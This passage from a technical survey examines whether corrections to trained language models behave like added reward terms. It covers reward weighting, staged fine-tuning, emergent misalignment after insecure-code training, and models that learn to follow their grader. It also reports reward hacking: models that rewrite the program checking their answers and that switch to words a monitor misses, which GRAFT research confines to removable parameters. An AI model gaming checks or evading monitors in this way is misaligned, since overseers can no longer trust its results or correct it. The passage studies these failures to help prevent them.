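A developer can also take the log-ratio from one pair of models and apply it to a third. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) adds the difference between two models' logits to the third model's logits, which multiplies each of the third model's next-token probabilities by a power of the ratio between the pair's probabilities for that token. Training two small models takes less compute than fine-tuning a large one.

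The ratio for a whole answer gives the added reward, which applies to any base model, but the ratio for a single token also depends on how the small models would finish the answer. Suppose the small models are the reference model and the model tuned on the first reward in the example above. The large model also starts with X half the time, but it then continues with r 999 times out of 1,000, so X is a poor start for it. The exact correction would make the large model choose Y 95 per cent of the time. The token ratios borrowed from the small models make it choose Y only 42 per cent of the time, because X often leads to g in those models.

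### Looking ahead while writing

In a reward-guided model, the exact probability of the next token depends on what can follow it. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) derives the general form of this probability and finds that it includes a lookahead term, which sums over every way of finishing the answer. No method can compute that sum for long answers, so the paper estimates it with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial answers in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others.

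Another option is to train a value function that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. If the reference model finishes the answer, X averages 0.5 on each reward and Y averages 0.75. Adding the two rewards' values gives 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so at temperature 0.25 the model starts with Y 88 per cent of the time, which is exactly right. The values add because they are all calculated for the same policy, the reference model.

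Assuming that the reference model finishes the answer can also cause errors. Under the first reward alone, this assumption again gives X a value of 0.5. But a model guided by that reward would nearly always write g next, so X is worth more. A model using this value function would start with Y 73 per cent of the time, when the exact figure is 42 per cent. The calculation gave the right result for the sum of the rewards only because Xg and Xr have the same total reward.

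Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use value functions when nobody knows how to weight the objectives. At each stage they solve

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $V_g$ is the expected final reward on objective $g$, the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the values count. The policy has to do well under whichever weights are worst for it. For any fixed weights, the usual formula for a KL penalty gives the best policy, so the remaining task is to find the worst weights. In practice, the method samples several candidate blocks of text from the reference model, adjusts the weights in a few quick steps and keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

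Suppose one block has values of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another has 0.5 for both. A plain sum ranks the first block higher, 1.1 to 1. If $\lambda$ is large, the worst-case weights shift towards safety and the second block ranks higher. In tests with up to ten objectives, the method did better than the alternatives on whichever objective scored lowest. At every stage, it adds a weighted sum of values to the reference model's log-probabilities. The weights change with the prompt and the text so far, so the designer generally can't replace this weighted sum with one fixed sum of the rewards.

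## Do corrections to trained language models behave like separate added terms?

Corrections to trained language models sometimes behave like separate added terms, but mainly on prompts similar to those used in training. On other prompts, they can change behaviour in ways that don't follow from the added reward. The theory gives the best behaviour for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt.

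### Is there a reward to add to?

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained agent need not pursue its training reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The button played no part in producing the action, so training gives the agent no tendency to press it, even if the agent later learns what the button does. On this view, a reward shapes behaviour without describing a goal inside the agent, so the agent may have no internal goal to which a correction term could be added.

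The essay argues that when training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much. But the essay covers only policy-gradient methods and does not yet analyse agents that start as pretrained language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

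The additive account can avoid most of this dispute. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success used to train it, and the additive account doesn't require the two to match. It only requires the agent to behave as if it were maximising some reward. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability meets this requirement, as long as the environment stays the same.

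However, a reward that fits an agent's behaviour in training may not predict what it does elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. If a designer added a bonus for collecting gems, "coin plus gems" might describe the corrected agent perfectly in the training levels, but the agent might still run right when the coin was moved to the left.

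Højmark and colleagues tested whether language models learn to follow the grader, the program or model that scores their answers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in opposite styles.

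On this test, checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training generally sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less. In a test where the model had to break a promise to complete its task, the later checkpoint's honesty also depended more on what the documents said about the grader. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards raised its average score for following the grader from 33 to 86 points.

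If a developer adds a penalty for dishonesty to such a model, the model may become honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. It need not seek reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that seek a grader's approval as a means to something else.

### Training on a sum of rewards

Developers often add rewards directly, but the training algorithm can change how much each one counts. GRPO, for example, rescales rewards after adding them, while GDPO rescales them before.

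In a tool-calling task used by Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, each answer earns between −3 and 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The table shows a made-up group of four answers. The signals are rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, before GDPO's final rescaling across the whole batch.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Sum | GRPO signal | GDPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
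| Right call, right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

Under GRPO, using the right format raises the signal by 0.33. If all four calls were right, only the format would vary, and using the right format would raise the signal by 2, about six times as much. A reward's effective weight therefore depends on how much the other rewards vary. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training models to turn music into programs, notes that the rewards that vary most can dominate the sum, whatever weights the developer intended.

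These effective weights can also change during training. *SAW* (2026) trained a model on tool calling with equal weights for the correctness and format rewards. The correctness reward soon levelled off and almost stopped varying, while the format reward kept changing. Format would therefore have counted for more later in training, although the developer's weights stayed the same.

GDPO prevents one reward from dominating another, but its training signal no longer tracks the sum of the rewards. In the table, it gives the two middle answers the same signal, although their total rewards differ by 5. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same signal to all answers with the same total reward, while rescaling the rewards separately generally does not.

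Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the tool-calling task for 100 steps. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third method comes closest to maximising the plain sum, because it keeps the rewards at their original sizes. An optimal model would nearly always use the right format, since this earns an extra point and the other results suggest it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the model never learned the format, so these runs stopped far short of the optimum.

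Another of their experiments better supports treating a correction as a separate term. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write short programs that pass tests, then trained another copy with a third reward for programs that run without errors. The table shows the GDPO results with and without the third reward.

| Benchmark | Tests passed | Answers too long | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% → 67.8% | 5.0% → 8.5% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
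| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 14.3% → 15.8% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 18.4% → 13.6% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% → 45.1% | 10.8% → 10.6% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

The new reward mostly worked as intended. Errors fell on every benchmark, and the share of tests passed fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. But both copies trained on all their rewards from the start, so this doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a reward term after training.

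### Training in stages

In theory, the order of two corrections doesn't matter if each stage has a KL penalty for diverging from the previous stage's model. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, usually has no such penalty.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied training a model on preferences with DPO and then with supervised fine-tuning. They prove that, for some data sets, the final model stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. If training instead switches between the objectives at random, it converges to whatever compromise the developer chooses.

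They saw the same problem in Pythia-1B, a small language model. The final model favoured the supervised objective even when the preference stage was five times as long. They also trained Llama-3-8B with different amounts of each kind of training. After separate stages, its answers won 57 to 66 per cent of comparisons with reference answers. After alternating training, they won 86 to 88 per cent. Scores for general knowledge (MMLU) differed by at most about 3 points, so most of the loss was in what the model had learned from preferences.

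Training on both objectives at once also worked well, with win rates of 82 to 88 per cent, but it needed more computation. In the Pythia tests, it took over 50 per cent longer than training in stages.

Reversing the order, so that preference training comes second, may not prevent forgetting. Preference training has a KL penalty, but Fernando and colleagues argue that it doesn't protect behaviour on the supervised stage's prompts. The same weakness led Li and colleagues to freeze the base model in Q-Adapter. The forgetting doesn't contradict the theory, which requires a penalty on every prompt where the developer wants to keep the old behaviour.

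### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

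If a reward for insecure code applied only to coding prompts, the optimal model would answer all other prompts as before. One can still describe the fine-tuned model as maximising an added reward, but that reward also has the unintended effect of favouring hostile answers to ordinary questions.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose a language model scores each answer by a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score. Fernando and colleagues use a model of this kind in their proof. If training changes the weights by $\delta$, then

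$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y|x) + \delta \cdot \phi(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. At temperature 1, the change in weights acts as an added reward of $\delta \cdot \phi$. But this reward applies to every prompt where the features occur, including prompts that were not in the training data.

Suppose insecure code has two features, "contains a security flaw" and "harms the user", and training needs to raise its score by 4. The smallest change that does this, measured by the sum of the squared changes in the weights, adds 2 to each feature's weight. Harmful medical advice has only the second feature, so its score rises by 2 and its odds of being chosen over a harmless answer rise about sevenfold.

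If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, the code would not harm the user. Training would then add the whole 4 to the first feature, and the medical advice would stay the same. Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, and neither did models trained on secure code.

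The effect was also stronger on prompts that resembled the training data. For example, asking a model to answer in Python code made misaligned answers more common. This fits the simplified model, since such prompts probably share more features with the training data. Real networks are much more complicated, though, and nobody has shown that they have a single feature for harm.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from inside networks. Fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could also be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. None of 29 learning schedules let a model learn the narrow task equally well and still give better-aligned answers elsewhere.

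Stopping training early may not help either. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, but the model trained on insecure code kept improving at its narrow task after that.

The cause and size of emergent misalignment are still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The usual scores also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

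*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

Removing a behaviour can have broad effects too. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, and found misaligned answers in other areas. By contrast, Betley and colleagues found that training models to comply with harmful requests did not produce the same broad misalignment. Developers therefore have to test whether changing refusals causes harm elsewhere, because they can't assume either result.

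### Data sets whose effects do not add

Testing each data set separately and adding up the effects can fail to predict the effect of training on them together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some training data had little effect on small models by itself but a large effect when combined with harmless data.

They suggest an explanation based on ordinary regression. Suppose a shop offers a discount only on rainy days and records its sales only on those days. The shop can't tell from these records whether the rain or the discount increased sales. Records from rainy days without a discount would help to separate the two effects, and would change what the shop learns from the original records. Similarly, new training data can change which feature of the old data a model associates with a behaviour. Checking each data set separately could miss this interaction.

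### Confining a behaviour to removable parameters

A developer can also try to make a behaviour separable during training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, starting from a problem that affects ordinary penalties.

In one test, a small model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for words such as "actually" and "indeed". A monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". The last column of the table shows the effect of subtracting 1 when the monitor flags an answer.

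| Answer | Flagged | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | Yes | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. The additive theory predicts this because "indeed" gives the highest corrected reward. A larger penalty wouldn't help.

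Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to remove after training. Answers that the monitor flags update only the removable set, while other answers update both. The model is also trained on some tasks with the removable set switched off, so it learns to work without it.

One test of GRAFT trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic task where the model could cheat in three ways, mainly by rewriting the program that checked its answer. The monitor could detect only one of the three. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using that method but cheated in another way about 26 per cent of the time. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of tasks during training, but almost never after the removable parameters were taken out. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible,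 its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

When both sets of parameters learned from every answer, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after Ward and colleagues removed one set, so the separation did not happen by itself.

A larger test used Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half the recordings contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The model without fine-tuning cheated about 30 per cent of the time, as did one trained on data with all the cheating removed. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, so the comparison was less clear. Each result came from a single training run. A developer also may not want a model to ignore instructions in this way.

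GRAFT can also remove useful skills if they are stored in the wrong set of parameters. If the model always cheats during training, it produces no honest answers for the reward to reinforce. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how common that failure is.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a related pretraining method for storing potentially harmful knowledge in separate modules that developers can switch on or off.

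### Adding changes in weights

Developers can also train two changes separately and add them to the same model. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, start with a pretrained model that has weights $\Phi$ and a version with weights $\Theta$ that has learned to follow instructions. The difference, $\Delta = \Theta - \Phi$, represents the instruction training. They then train the pretrained model on new documents, which gives another change, $\Psi$, and combine the two:

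$$\Omega = \Phi + \alpha\Psi + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each change.

In the simplified model above, when two weight changes are added together, their implied rewards add exactly. In a deep network, the effect of one change can depend on the other. Suppose a network multiplies two weights that both start at 1. Raising either weight to 2 increases the output by 1, but raising both increases it by 3, so the interaction adds 1. If both changes are half as large, the interaction adds only 0.25.

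This may help explain why Fleshman and Van Durme got good results across models and data sets with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 0.5. They tested the method on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and used news articles from 2020 as one source of new knowledge. The combined models answered questions about the new material better than models fine-tuned in the usual ways, and did about as well as the original instruction-tuned models on unrelated questions.

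The method requires access to the weights of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Changes trained separately can be incompatible. Other researchers have reduced this problem by starting the changes from the same initial values, but a developer who downloads a finished model can't do that. Combining the models' probabilities, as Shi and colleagues did, avoids adding weights but requires running several models at once. Fleshman and Van Durme tested only factual questions, so it is unclear whether, for example, a correction to a model's honesty would survive being added to other changes.
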